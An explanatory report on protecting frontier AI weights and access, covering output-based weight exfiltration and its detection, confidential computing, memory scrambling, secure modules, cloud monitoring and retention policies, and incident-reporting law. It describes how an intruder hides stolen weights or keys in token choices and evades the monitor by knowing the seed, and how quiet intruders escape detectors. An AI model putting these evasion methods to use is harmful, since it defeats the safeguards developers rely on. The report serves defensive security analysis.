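An intruder who controls a server can hide the weights in the model's answers instead of sending them as a file. At most steps of an answer, the model has several plausible next words, and the intruder can encode a little data in the choice between them. The answers still read normally, so a filter that looks for strange text could miss them. The intruder could then collect the answers through ordinary customer accounts.

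Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a server's answers by rerunning them on a trusted machine. The server picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. The trusted machine should pick the same tokens if it has the same model, prompt and seed, so a difference may indicate tampering. Checking a finished answer takes less computation than generating it, because the trusted machine can process all the answer's tokens at once.

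The check was tested on several open models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, it reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%. With that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one, and the model might be out of date by then.

The difficulty is that honest machines also disagree, because tiny rounding differences can tip the choice between two tokens that are almost tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four models and found at least one such mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. They also tried the earlier classification rule with an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. The alarm went off in nearly every honest run of 250 answers, and it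 missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed. (Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine the ratings into an alarm.)

Their own monitor adds up evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1, raises the score when an answer contains mismatches that rounding seldom explains, and can lower it otherwise. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. As long as normal traffic stays like the traffic used to set up the monitor, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

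This monitor caught every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It did much worse when the intruder knew the seed and could hide data where honest machines often disagree. In the 250-answer test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught an attack that hid 0.03 bits per token.

At that rate, sending out harrier-4's weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, or more than 25 years at 300,000 tokens a second. Compressing the weights a hundredfold would reduce this to about 100 days. But a thief who already had the encrypted weights would need only the encryption key, and a 256-bit key would fit in about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers.

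Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both studies, though there is no known public statement that the company checks its own models' answers this way. The check would also be awkward to do on a partner's cloud, because whoever reruns the answers needs the prompts, which Anthropic can't see on Bedrock by default. Amazon would have to run it, which would help against an intruder on Amazon's servers but not against Amazon itself.

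### Confidential computing, from encrypted file to answer

An ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing moves this step into protected hardware, out of reach of the rest of the machine and the people who operate it. For harrier-4 on a cloud company's server, it would work roughly like this:

1. Northgate encrypts the weights, gives the cloud company the encrypted file and keeps the key.
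2. The server starts up in a protected mode. The hardware records a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the record with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed proof of the machine's state is called attestation.
3. Northgate's key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software Northgate has approved.
4. If both checks succeed, the key server sends the key in a form that only this protected hardware can read.
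5. The hardware decrypts the weights inside its protected area and runs the model. Prompts arrive encrypted, and answers leave encrypted.

If an administrator at the cloud company adds a copying tool to the software, the fingerprint changes and the server doesn't get the key. Copying the stored file yields only encrypted data. The method should therefore stop a rogue technician, or an intruder who has taken over the operating system around the protected area.

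Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. If the approved version has a flaw that lets an intruder read its memory, the server still passes the check and receives the key.

The developer also has to trust whoever makes the hardware. A cloud company can't easily forge a signature from an Nvidia chip. But Amazon designs its own Nitro system and Trainium accelerators, so a developer that uses them relies on Amazon to report honestly what the hardware is running. Confidential computing on such hardware would do little to settle Habryka's dispute with Anthropic, which was about theft by the cloud company itself.

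#### Who uses it

Cloud and chip companies already sell most of the components needed to protect weights on shared or rented hardware, but developers are still working out how to run frontier models on them. Gekker and colleagues describe ongoing projects by Microsoft and OpenAI on Azure, and by Amazon and Anthropic on AWS. Anthropic has also co-published a white paper on confidential inference.

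According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), Google places Gemini models in protected areas of its own AI chips for a service called Private AI Compute. Protecting the weights is easier in this case because Google owns both the model and the chips. It is harder for Cirrascale's Gemini appliance, which has to protect them inside a customer's own building.

Jain and colleagues report that most inference still runs without confidential computing, which adds roughly 10% to 20% to response times.

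#### Physical attacks and mixed clusters

The accelerator's memory is a weak point even in protected mode. Jain and colleagues explain that Nvidia's chips control who can read this memory but don't encrypt its contents, because a model reads its weights at every step and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Somebody who attached a probe to the hardware and got around the access controls could therefore recover the weights. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The developer therefore has to rely on the data centre's locks, guards and staff to prevent them.

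Every machine that handles the weights also needs protection, because a single unprotected server can expose them. With Nvidia's hardware, the largest group of chips that can share a protected area is a single rack. Traffic between racks travels over networks that this protection doesn't cover. A developer that rents a mix of old and new chips in several regions will probably find it hard to protect them all.

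Thiergart and colleagues also found that the isolation of the accelerator's memory on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a protected area in the server's main processor, so a flaw in that area could expose the weights. They found that current products cannot stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations to copy data out.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues built, is software meant to make the raw contents of a server's memory useless to a thief. They describe three ways to get at those contents while a model is serving customers:

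- Another customer's machine, or one that has no part in running the model, reaches the accelerator's memory through the shared network or a spare connection.
- Another customer's accelerator reads the memory over the links that join the chips.
- Somebody in the building attaches a device to the server and records the data that passes through.

With each method, the thief gets raw bytes but no record of which part of the model is where. On an ordinary server the thief hardly needs that record, because standard software stores the model's layers in order and in large unbroken blocks. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in small pieces, and only the software that runs the model has the record of where they are. CloakLM also slows copying by sending dummy traffic over the connection between the main processor and the accelerator.

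Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against two known attacks. In one, they copied the memory of an unprotected server and reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time. CloakLM's dummy traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The other attack requires a recording device, which the experiment simulated in software. The target was a small classifier that chooses between two answers. Without protection, the attack could reconstruct the classifier perfectly. With the layers shuffled, the copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than chance.

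CloakLM caused no measurable delay once a model was running. The dummy traffic slowed start-up by about 9 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds for one with 30 billion.

This is good protection for something so cheap, but eight hours is a short test. A state that had saved a copy of the memory could work on it for months, perhaps with a better method. Jain and colleagues want to make theft more expensive and don't claim to make it impossible. They did not test an attack through another customer's accelerator.

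The larger problem for rented hardware is that CloakLM relies on an honest host. An intruder who controls the operating system, or the hypervisor that divides a machine among customers, can read the map. The cloud company normally runs the hypervisor on a rented server, so CloakLM could protect harrier-4 from the company's other customers but not from the company itself.

### Models that need a key

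Wang and colleagues' method, ADALOC, finds the 5% of a network's neurons with the largest weights and sets those weights to zero. The removed values serve as the key, and an authorised user can restore them inside protected hardware. A thief who copies the model without these values gets one that guesses almost at random.

Without its key, an image model that sorts pictures into 100 categories fell from 81.4% accuracy to 1.2%. A text classifier with four categories fell from 87.2% to 25.3%.

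With earlier keying methods, retraining a locked model to update it could make it work again without the key. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models locked with three of these methods reached up to 93.4% accuracy without the key after an update. ADALOC avoids this by changing only the key's weights during an update, so the owner has to send out only the new key, not the whole model.

The researchers also simulated theft by retraining locked models on up to a fifth of the original kind of data. Their best result was 28.3% accuracy on a task where the unlocked model scored 92.6%. But all the models tested were small classifiers. Someone who stole a locked language model could retrain it on an enormous amount of public text, and there is no known test of whether ADALOC would withstand this.

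The key for harrier-4 would be roughly 50 gigabytes. Copying it out at 10 megabits a second would take about 11 hours, so an egress limit would protect it less well than the full model. The key also has to be in memory whenever the model runs, and an intruder who can read that memory gets the whole model. Keying is more useful for copies in storage or in transit to a customer, though ordinary encryption already protects those.

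### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues describe a proposed device, the secure weight module, that would hold the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case. Users could run the model but could not read the device's memory. The device would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, whereas even the best confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

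Companies already keep encryption keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules, but those contain fairly simple chips. A weight module would need a full AI accelerator, and a model as large as harrier-4 would need several. In the proposed design, the weights go into a store that accepts data only once, and fixed pathways let the chip calculate with them without copying them out. If somebody breaks into the case, the device can erase its contents.

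Gekker and colleagues suggest that the protection should slow a model down by less than 10%. They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and think the complete module is probably several years from production.

The module would also have to let answers out, and somebody could train an imitation of the model on them. The module could make this harder by returning only the output text, without the underlying probabilities. Decades of research have established which operations are safe to allow on devices that hold encryption keys, but nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models.

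### The SL5 Standard and the cost of isolation

Thiergart and colleagues' *SL5 Standard*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, would combine several of these barriers with guarded buildings and vetted staff to reach the top of RAND's scale. Weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. The draft sets strict rules for them:

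- Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network link connects it directly to another enclave.
- Its accelerators run only code that the developer has tested and signed.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt.
- Any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted drives.

The hardware limit on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. The draft therefore suggests shrinking outputs inside the enclave, for example by removing the model's written reasoning and sending out only the final answer.

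Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for a developer that uses its best models for its own AI research, with most users inside the company. The draft's rules would be extremely restrictive for a cloud service because the public can't have access to any part of the network, so customers could not send requests over the internet. Claude Mythos Preview could not run under these rules, because its approved partners reach it through online platforms.

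Northgate could still serve people who worked inside the closed network, much as Los Alamos runs o3 on a classified network. To keep harrier-4 in ten regions, Northgate would need ten sites built to rules based on those for US intelligence facilities, and somebody would have to carry the weights to each one. Training a model across several sites might become impossible. The buildings and chips also take years to prepare, so a developer that might need this protection has to start well before it knows whether it will.

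Most of the barriers are still proposals or research prototypes:

| Barrier | Status | Cost to an ordinary cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | In use at Anthropic, in a form it called preliminary in 2025 | Low for text, higher for images, speech and video |
| Rerunning answers to find hidden data | Tested on open models with up to 32 billion parameters | Extra computing, and a trusted machine that sees the prompts |
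| Confidential computing | On sale; developers and clouds are working to extend it to frontier models | Responses roughly 10% to 20% slower |
| CloakLM | Research prototype | Slower start-up |
| Model keying | Tested on small classifiers | Protected hardware for the key |
| Secure weight modules | Proposed, probably several years away | New hardware, with a target of less than 10% slowdown |
| SL5 weight enclaves | Draft standard | No access over the internet |

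## Monitoring and tracing use when a partner runs the model

Hardware that keeps the weights from leaving a data centre does not stop an unauthorised person from using the model with a working login. Someone has to detect that person from their requests, which the developer may never see when a partner runs the model.

### What the developer can see

A developer sees nearly everything that happens on its own API. OpenAI keeps logs of prompts, answers and the results of its automated checks for up to 30 days by default. It leaves some approved customers' content out of these logs, but it can withdraw this exemption for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It has to give the customer written notice first, which is fair but also warns any customer that is misusing the model.

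With a product such as GitHub Copilot, the model's developer may see the prompts, but only under GitHub's account name. When the model runs on an air-gapped machine in a customer's building, the developer sees nothing. The big cloud platforms fall between these extremes, and their rules vary by model.

Amazon runs its own misuse checks on Bedrock. In spring 2026, AWS told customers in its documentation that it might send model developers anonymised figures from its classifiers. Anthropic could learn from such figures that attempts at some kind of misuse were rising, but not who was behind them. AWS has since removed that statement. The setting that once let Bedrock share requests with a model's developer still exists, but AWS now labels it "legacy" and shares nothing when a customer turns it on.

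Google Cloud sorts models into three groups:

- For ordinary Gemini models, Google logs prompts only when its classifiers detect something suspicious, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.
- For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google may log all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own environment. Its staff can't review them if the customer has a master agreement.
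- For other developers' "Advanced AI", which includes every Claude Mythos and Fable model and OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol, Google logs everything for up to 30 days, and its staff may assess flagged prompts.

A large bank can therefore use Google's own cyber model without human review by Google, but Google's staff may read what the same bank asks Claude Fable.

On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft monitors OpenAI's models for misuse without sharing prompts with OpenAI, while Anthropic monitors Claude. When Microsoft finds recurring signs of abuse, it may select a sample of prompts for its reviewers, who look them up by request number and need a manager's approval. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) notes that flagged Claude requests can go to Anthropic's Trust and Safety staff even when the model runs on Azure's machines.

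### Zero retention against the need for records

Many banks, hospitals and law firms buy AI models only with zero data retention, which means the provider discards each prompt and answer after responding. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare it with earlier ones.

Some misuse is visible only when requests are compared with one another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless one request at a time. A request sent with stolen credentials may be suspicious only because the account's owner has never sent anything like it.

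Anthropic therefore stopped offering zero retention by default for its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026 it has required records to be kept for 30 days for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors, on every platform that offers them. Automated systems analyse the records, and a small group of approved reviewers can read conversations, mainly those the systems flag. Each time a reviewer does so, it is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

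The rule is the same everywhere, but it doesn't give Anthropic the same view everywhere:

| Where the customer uses Fable 5 | Who keeps the records | Who reviews flagged requests | What reaches Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API or Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Prompts and answers |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No prompts or answers |
| Google's platform | Google | Google | Unclear |
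| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Prompts and answers |

Google's entry is unclear because the two companies' documents don't agree. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, whereas Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's automated tools analyse the records inside Google's cloud, and Google says that model providers run such tools. But one of the pages may be out of date.

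Bedrock's terms have already changed once, when Fable 5 launched and customers had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, where staff could review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) collected objections. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model developers. A healthcare customer had a contract with AWS covering patients' data but none with Anthropic. A practitioner in Germany called the terms a deal breaker.

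Customers also disliked that AWS introduced the new setting at the same time as the models, without warning security teams. Farris's firm, Securosis, pointed out that anyone with one of the relevant keys could change the setting for the whole account. AWS's activity log also recorded that change under a different heading from ordinary Bedrock events, so a customer's existing alarms could miss it.

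Microsoft had similar worries as a Claude user. It reportedly restricted its employees' access to Fable 5 because of the retention rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*.

These objections are reasonable, because a month of a bank's prompts is valuable to a thief and every extra company that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. AWS addressed part of the complaint by keeping the records itself and having its own staff do the reviews. As a result, Anthropic can no longer see Fable 5's traffic on Bedrock. It's unclear whether AWS tells Anthropic which accounts it has flagged.

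The retention rule makes it harder for a thief to use Fable 5 on Bedrock without leaving a record. A thief with an administrator's credential can turn off the customer's own prompt log, but if they set retention to zero, Bedrock refuses their requests to the model unless AWS has approved the account for zero retention.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers and the three big cloud companies. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it should work:

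1. The customer uses the model as before, and the filters that check each request in real time stay on.
2. Records of the prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud storage. The customer can hold the encryption keys and decides who has access.
3. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records. They look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials.
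4. When the systems find a worrying pattern, they alert the customer, whose own staff review it. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the records.

Using the customer's own storage, giving the customer control of the keys and fully automating the review are separate options. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

"Zero retention" slightly overstates what EFS does, because someone other than Anthropic still keeps the data. At a bank, for example, staff already cleared to read confidential material can review an alert, and the bank doesn't have to add Anthropic to its list of companies that hold customers' data.

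Sending alerts to the customer makes sense for stolen credentials, because the customer's security team can ask the employee whether they sent the requests and can cancel the key. Anthropic could not do either as easily, particularly if Amazon or Microsoft issued the key.

Under the system described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window, so outsiders can't judge how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to escape notice. It also hasn't explained why the standard retention period is 30 days. The 100 customers were large companies that chose to take part, so their approval doesn't show what smaller firms need.

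EFS also works badly if the customer is the problem. An employee who runs the security team, or an intruder who has taken over the company's cloud account, might see the alert first and be able to delete the records. The announcement doesn't explain what happens if a customer ignores an alert, or whether Anthropic gets any notice.

OpenAI's rival system handles this case better. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its category and severity, which is enough to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer can appeal by choosing to share the relevant records. The two companies' approaches have been fairly similar since EFS, although Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system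 as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the August preview with Anthropic's retention rule. The main difference is that OpenAI has committed to receiving a signal.

Neither company has published figures on how many intruders its system catches. Anthropic planned to make EFS broadly available in autumn 2026, but in November its *Covered Models* still described the rollout in the future tense. Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with true zero retention, which on Bedrock lasts until 31 December. Anthropic can withdraw this option in response to misuse. For now, some of the companies whose credentials are most worth stealing have the real-time filters but no monitoring across requests.

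### Tracing a request to a person

Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer, finds that somebody has used harrier-4 without authorisation through the account of Priya's employer, the contractor that labels its data. If the contractor's 30 labellers share one key, Northgate can't tell which of them was responsible, and cancelling the key would stop all 30 from working. If each labeller had a separate credential, the log would show that Priya's was used, and Northgate could cancel only hers.

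This identifies the owner of the credential, who may not be the person who used it. Priya could have lent it to a friend, or someone could have stolen it. Northgate can narrow down who used it by accepting the credential only from her employer's network, much as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, or only from a laptop whose chip stores a secret that nobody can copy. If someone then tries the credential from another network or laptop, the attempt fails and Northgate learns that the credential may have leaked.

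Northgate can also compare each account with its own past use. If Priya has used harrier-3 about 200 times a day on weekdays for a year, 3,000 requests on a Sunday night are a reason to call her. Because this comparison needs a history, it helps least in the first weeks after a launch, when every approved user is trying something new and nobody knows what normal use looks like.

A marked test credential is a key that opens nothing. Northgate leaves it among a contractor's files and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. Nobody has an honest reason to try the key, so there should be very few false alarms. If each contractor gets a different key, the alarm also shows whose files the thief has been reading. Northgate could do the same with model names, by setting up a few that follow its usual pattern but connect to no model. People who guess at names, as the Discord group reportedly did,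 might try one of these first. But this catches only people who are searching for the model, because a contractor who already knows the right name would have no reason to try a fake one.

Monitoring and tracing use is harder on a partner's cloud. Amazon knows which account and credential sent a request, and the customer's administrator knows which employee holds the credential, but Northgate may know neither. It has to ask Amazon, which has to ask the customer, and each may want to consult a lawyer before answering. If a proxy reseller sent the request, the trail may end at whoever registered the account rather than the actual user.

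### One intruder among 10,000 accounts

A detector can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because honest users far outnumber intruders. Suppose Northgate has 10,000 accounts and an intruder is using one of them. Northgate's detector catches 95% of intruders and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts.

- Expected true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- Expected false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

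That is about 105 false alarms for each true one. A flagged account has about a 0.9% chance of being the intruder's (0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99)), so an analyst who cleared every alarm without looking would be right more than 99% of the time.

If each alarm takes half an hour to check, one run of the detector creates 50 hours of work. Northgate could manage that once a month, but to run the detector every day it would have to hire several people to check alarms full time.

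Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely improve the ratio of false alarms to true ones, which would still be about 100 to 1. To bring it down to 1 to 1, Northgate would have to wrongly flag only about 1 honest account in 10,500.

Adding a second test is a more realistic way to reduce false alarms. If the second test is independent of the first and equally accurate, and Northgate investigates only accounts that fail both, it can expect about one false alarm and 0.9 true ones. It would miss about 10% of intruders instead of 5%, which seems a good trade. But the tests probably won't be independent. An employee who travels to Tokyo will log in from a new network and at unusual hours, failing both tests for the same innocent reason.

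Restricting release to a shorter list of users also lowers the ratio of false alarms to true ones, as well as the chance of a leak. With 2,000 approved users and one intruder, the original detector would produce about 21 false alarms for each true one.

EFS divides the work among customers. A bank with 1,000 accounts would get about 10 false alarms from each run of a detector like Northgate's, and its security team could clear most of them with a quick message to a colleague. However, most banks would have no intruder in a given month, and staff who have cleared 100 false alarms in a row may check the next one less carefully.

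### Why quiet use is harder to notice

The 95% in this example is an average, and the figure varies widely between kinds of intruders. Some do things that most honest users don't. Someone who asks for working exploits triggers the filters for dangerous content, someone who resells access or collects training data sends an unusual number of requests, and the finance department notices a thief who runs up a huge bill.

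An intruder who uses the model to build a website does what thousands of paying customers do every day. Their prompts contain nothing unusual for the developer to look for, and they send few of them. Suppose the detector catches only 2% of such intruders and mistakenly flags 1% of honest users. Northgate would then face about 5,000 false alarms for each such intruder it found. Making the detector more sensitive wouldn't help much, since it would also flag more honest users.

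This is one reason why the Discord group could use Mythos for simple jobs without, as far as anyone knows, setting off an alarm. It also means that a lack of alarms is not good evidence that only approved people are using a model, since it mostly shows that nobody is using it conspicuously.

Checks on identity work better here because any request for harrier-4 from an unapproved account is a violation, whatever its content. Northgate should refuse such requests, but if one gets through, a simple daily comparison of the usage log with the list of approved accounts would find it. The comparison would raise a false alarm only when the list was wrong. It wouldn't find a thief using an approved person's credential, though. Detecting that requires checking the network and device used and comparing the activity with a baseline.

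Unauthorised use that seems harmless is still worth detecting, because an intruder can spend two weeks building websites with the model and then ask it for an exploit.

### Cutting off access

Whoever issued a credential can usually cancel it in minutes. For a stolen cloud key, that is the customer's administrator. For a contractor's login, it is the contractor's employer or the developer, whichever set it up.

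The cloud company can suspend the whole account, but its written procedures suit a customer who breaks the rules better than one whose access has been stolen. If AWS suspects abuse on Bedrock, it may email the address on the account to ask for an explanation, and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. Google may also contact the customer first. If nobody reads these messages, the thief has more time to use the model. Microsoft can slow an account down as well as suspend it, which limits the damage while the customer investigates.

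A developer whose model runs on a partner's platform has to ask the partner to cut off access. This can be fast when the request is simple, as in June 2026, when AWS withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all Bedrock users at Anthropic's request. Removing one intruder takes more work, because the developer may not know which account the intruder is using.

Cancelling the credential doesn't always end the access. A token the platform already issued may keep working until it expires, typically an hour later on Azure. If the stolen credential belonged to an administrator, the thief may have created others, which the customer also has to find and cancel. Copying the logs before cancelling any credentials is often worthwhile, because an intruder who notices the cut-off may try to erase whatever they can still reach.

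The intruder also keeps the answers they have already received. The victim can only respond to those answers, for example by repairing any software flaws they revealed, and it needs the records to find out what the answers were.

Thirty days of records may not be enough. The Storm-2139 group used stolen Azure keys for more than seven weeks after Microsoft discovered them. With a 30-day log, the records from roughly the first three weeks would have been deleted by the time the activity stopped, except for anything that automated checks had flagged. A quiet intruder's requests are the least likely to be flagged, so their records are the most likely to be lost. If the victim was using Fable 5 under the temporary zero-retention arrangement, there would be no prompts to examine unless the victim had kept its own copies.

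## Reporting duties and legal controls on access

Anthropic probably had no legal duty to tell any US state that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview through one of its vendors. California was the only state whose reporting law for frontier AI was in force in April 2026. That law covers unauthorised access only if someone accesses the model's weights and a person dies or is injured as a result. New York and Illinois use the same definition in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules are broader, but it is doubtful that they required a report either.

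### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online database of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.
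- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A person who sends prompts to an endpoint makes the server use the weights but never reads or copies them. The law defines a weight as a numerical parameter, so a person who receives only text has not had access to the weights, although a lawyer could argue that making the server use them is a form of access.

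| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not in force until January 2027 |
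| Illinois, SB 315 | The same four | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Not yet signed |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The model's involvement leads to serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | In force, but the Commission could not yet enforce it |

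In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

California's 15-day reporting rule applies to every frontier developer, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a duty of large developers. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report.

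New York's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025, which also covered unauthorised use of a frontier model if that use gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that version, Anthropic would at least have had to consider whether the Discord group's access qualified. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced this definition with California's. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

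New York still gives developers much less time than California to report an incident, and the 72-hour period can start before a developer has finished investigating. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), it starts when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028 it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make employees and contractors follow the framework.

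An audit like this could uncover a vendor with overly broad access, but only if the framework covers vendors' access. All three states require frameworks to describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer. Their laws don't specify whether a model in restricted release counts as unreleased. Either way, the requirement doesn't mention people who use a model without copying it.

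The EU's rules for the most capable models come from Article 55 of its AI Act. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, it requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets these deadlines for a first report:

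- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for violations of laws that protect fundamental rights

Under the Code, a developer must report a stolen model even if nobody gets hurt. If a thief copied the weights of Northgate's harrier-4, Northgate would have five days to tell the EU's AI Office. It would not have to tell California, New York or Illinois unless the theft later led to a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

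The Code also requires much more information than California's form, which requires little beyond a date, a "short and plain statement" and the reason the incident qualifies. A developer that follows the Code must explain the chain of events and its response, update the report at least every four weeks, and analyse the root cause in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. So even if Anthropic had voluntarily reported the April access to California, the public might not know.

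### Did Anthropic have to report the April access?

The known facts don't fit any part of California's definition. The Discord group used the model through an endpoint and reportedly built websites. Nobody has reported that the group copied the weights, that anyone was hurt, or that the model deceived Anthropic or escaped its control.

The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The published accounts of the incident don't give a figure for Mythos Preview. If it was below this threshold, SB 53 did not cover the model.

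The only account outsiders have of what the group did with Mythos comes from one participant, but only dramatic new facts would change the answer. Evidence that someone had used the model to find a software flaw, for example, would not be enough.

Even a much worse incident might not be reportable. Suppose an intruder had used Mythos Preview to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient had died. The intruder would not have had access to the weights. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and a cyberattack falls into that category only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The remaining ground for reporting is "loss of control", which the law doesn't define. The phrase usually means that people can no longer direct or stop a model, so a regulator would have to interpret it broadly to cover a developer that didn't know who was using its model.

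SB 53's section on whistleblowers defines incidents more widely, to include access to weights that damages property. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, namely those responsible for dealing with such incidents, but it doesn't create a duty to report. Bloomberg's source, who seems to have been a vendor's contractor, would probably not have qualified. The section also protects disclosures to officials and certain colleagues, not to journalists.

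The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act covers models on the EU market wherever their developers are based. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was on that market in April, when only about 50 organisations had approved access.

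Even if the rules did apply, the April access was probably not a serious incident. Anthropic would have had to decide whether it was a "serious cybersecurity breach". In favour of counting it, outsiders had used a model that Anthropic was withholding because of its hacking abilities, and the Code doesn't require a breach to injure anyone. But the Code's deadlines apply when a model's involvement leads to a breach, and in April the breach came first and led to the use of the model. Theft of weights is an exception because the Code lists it explicitly, but nobody is known to have taken any. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, which takes precedence over the Code's wording, also centres on harm such as death, property damage or disrupted infrastructure.

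The April access better fits the Code's definition of a near miss, a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. The Code sets no separate deadline for near misses. However, developers must give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies releasing each model, and update it if events seriously undermine that justification. If Anthropic had argued that Mythos Preview was safe because only approved organisations could use it, the April access was a good reason for an update. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic sent one.

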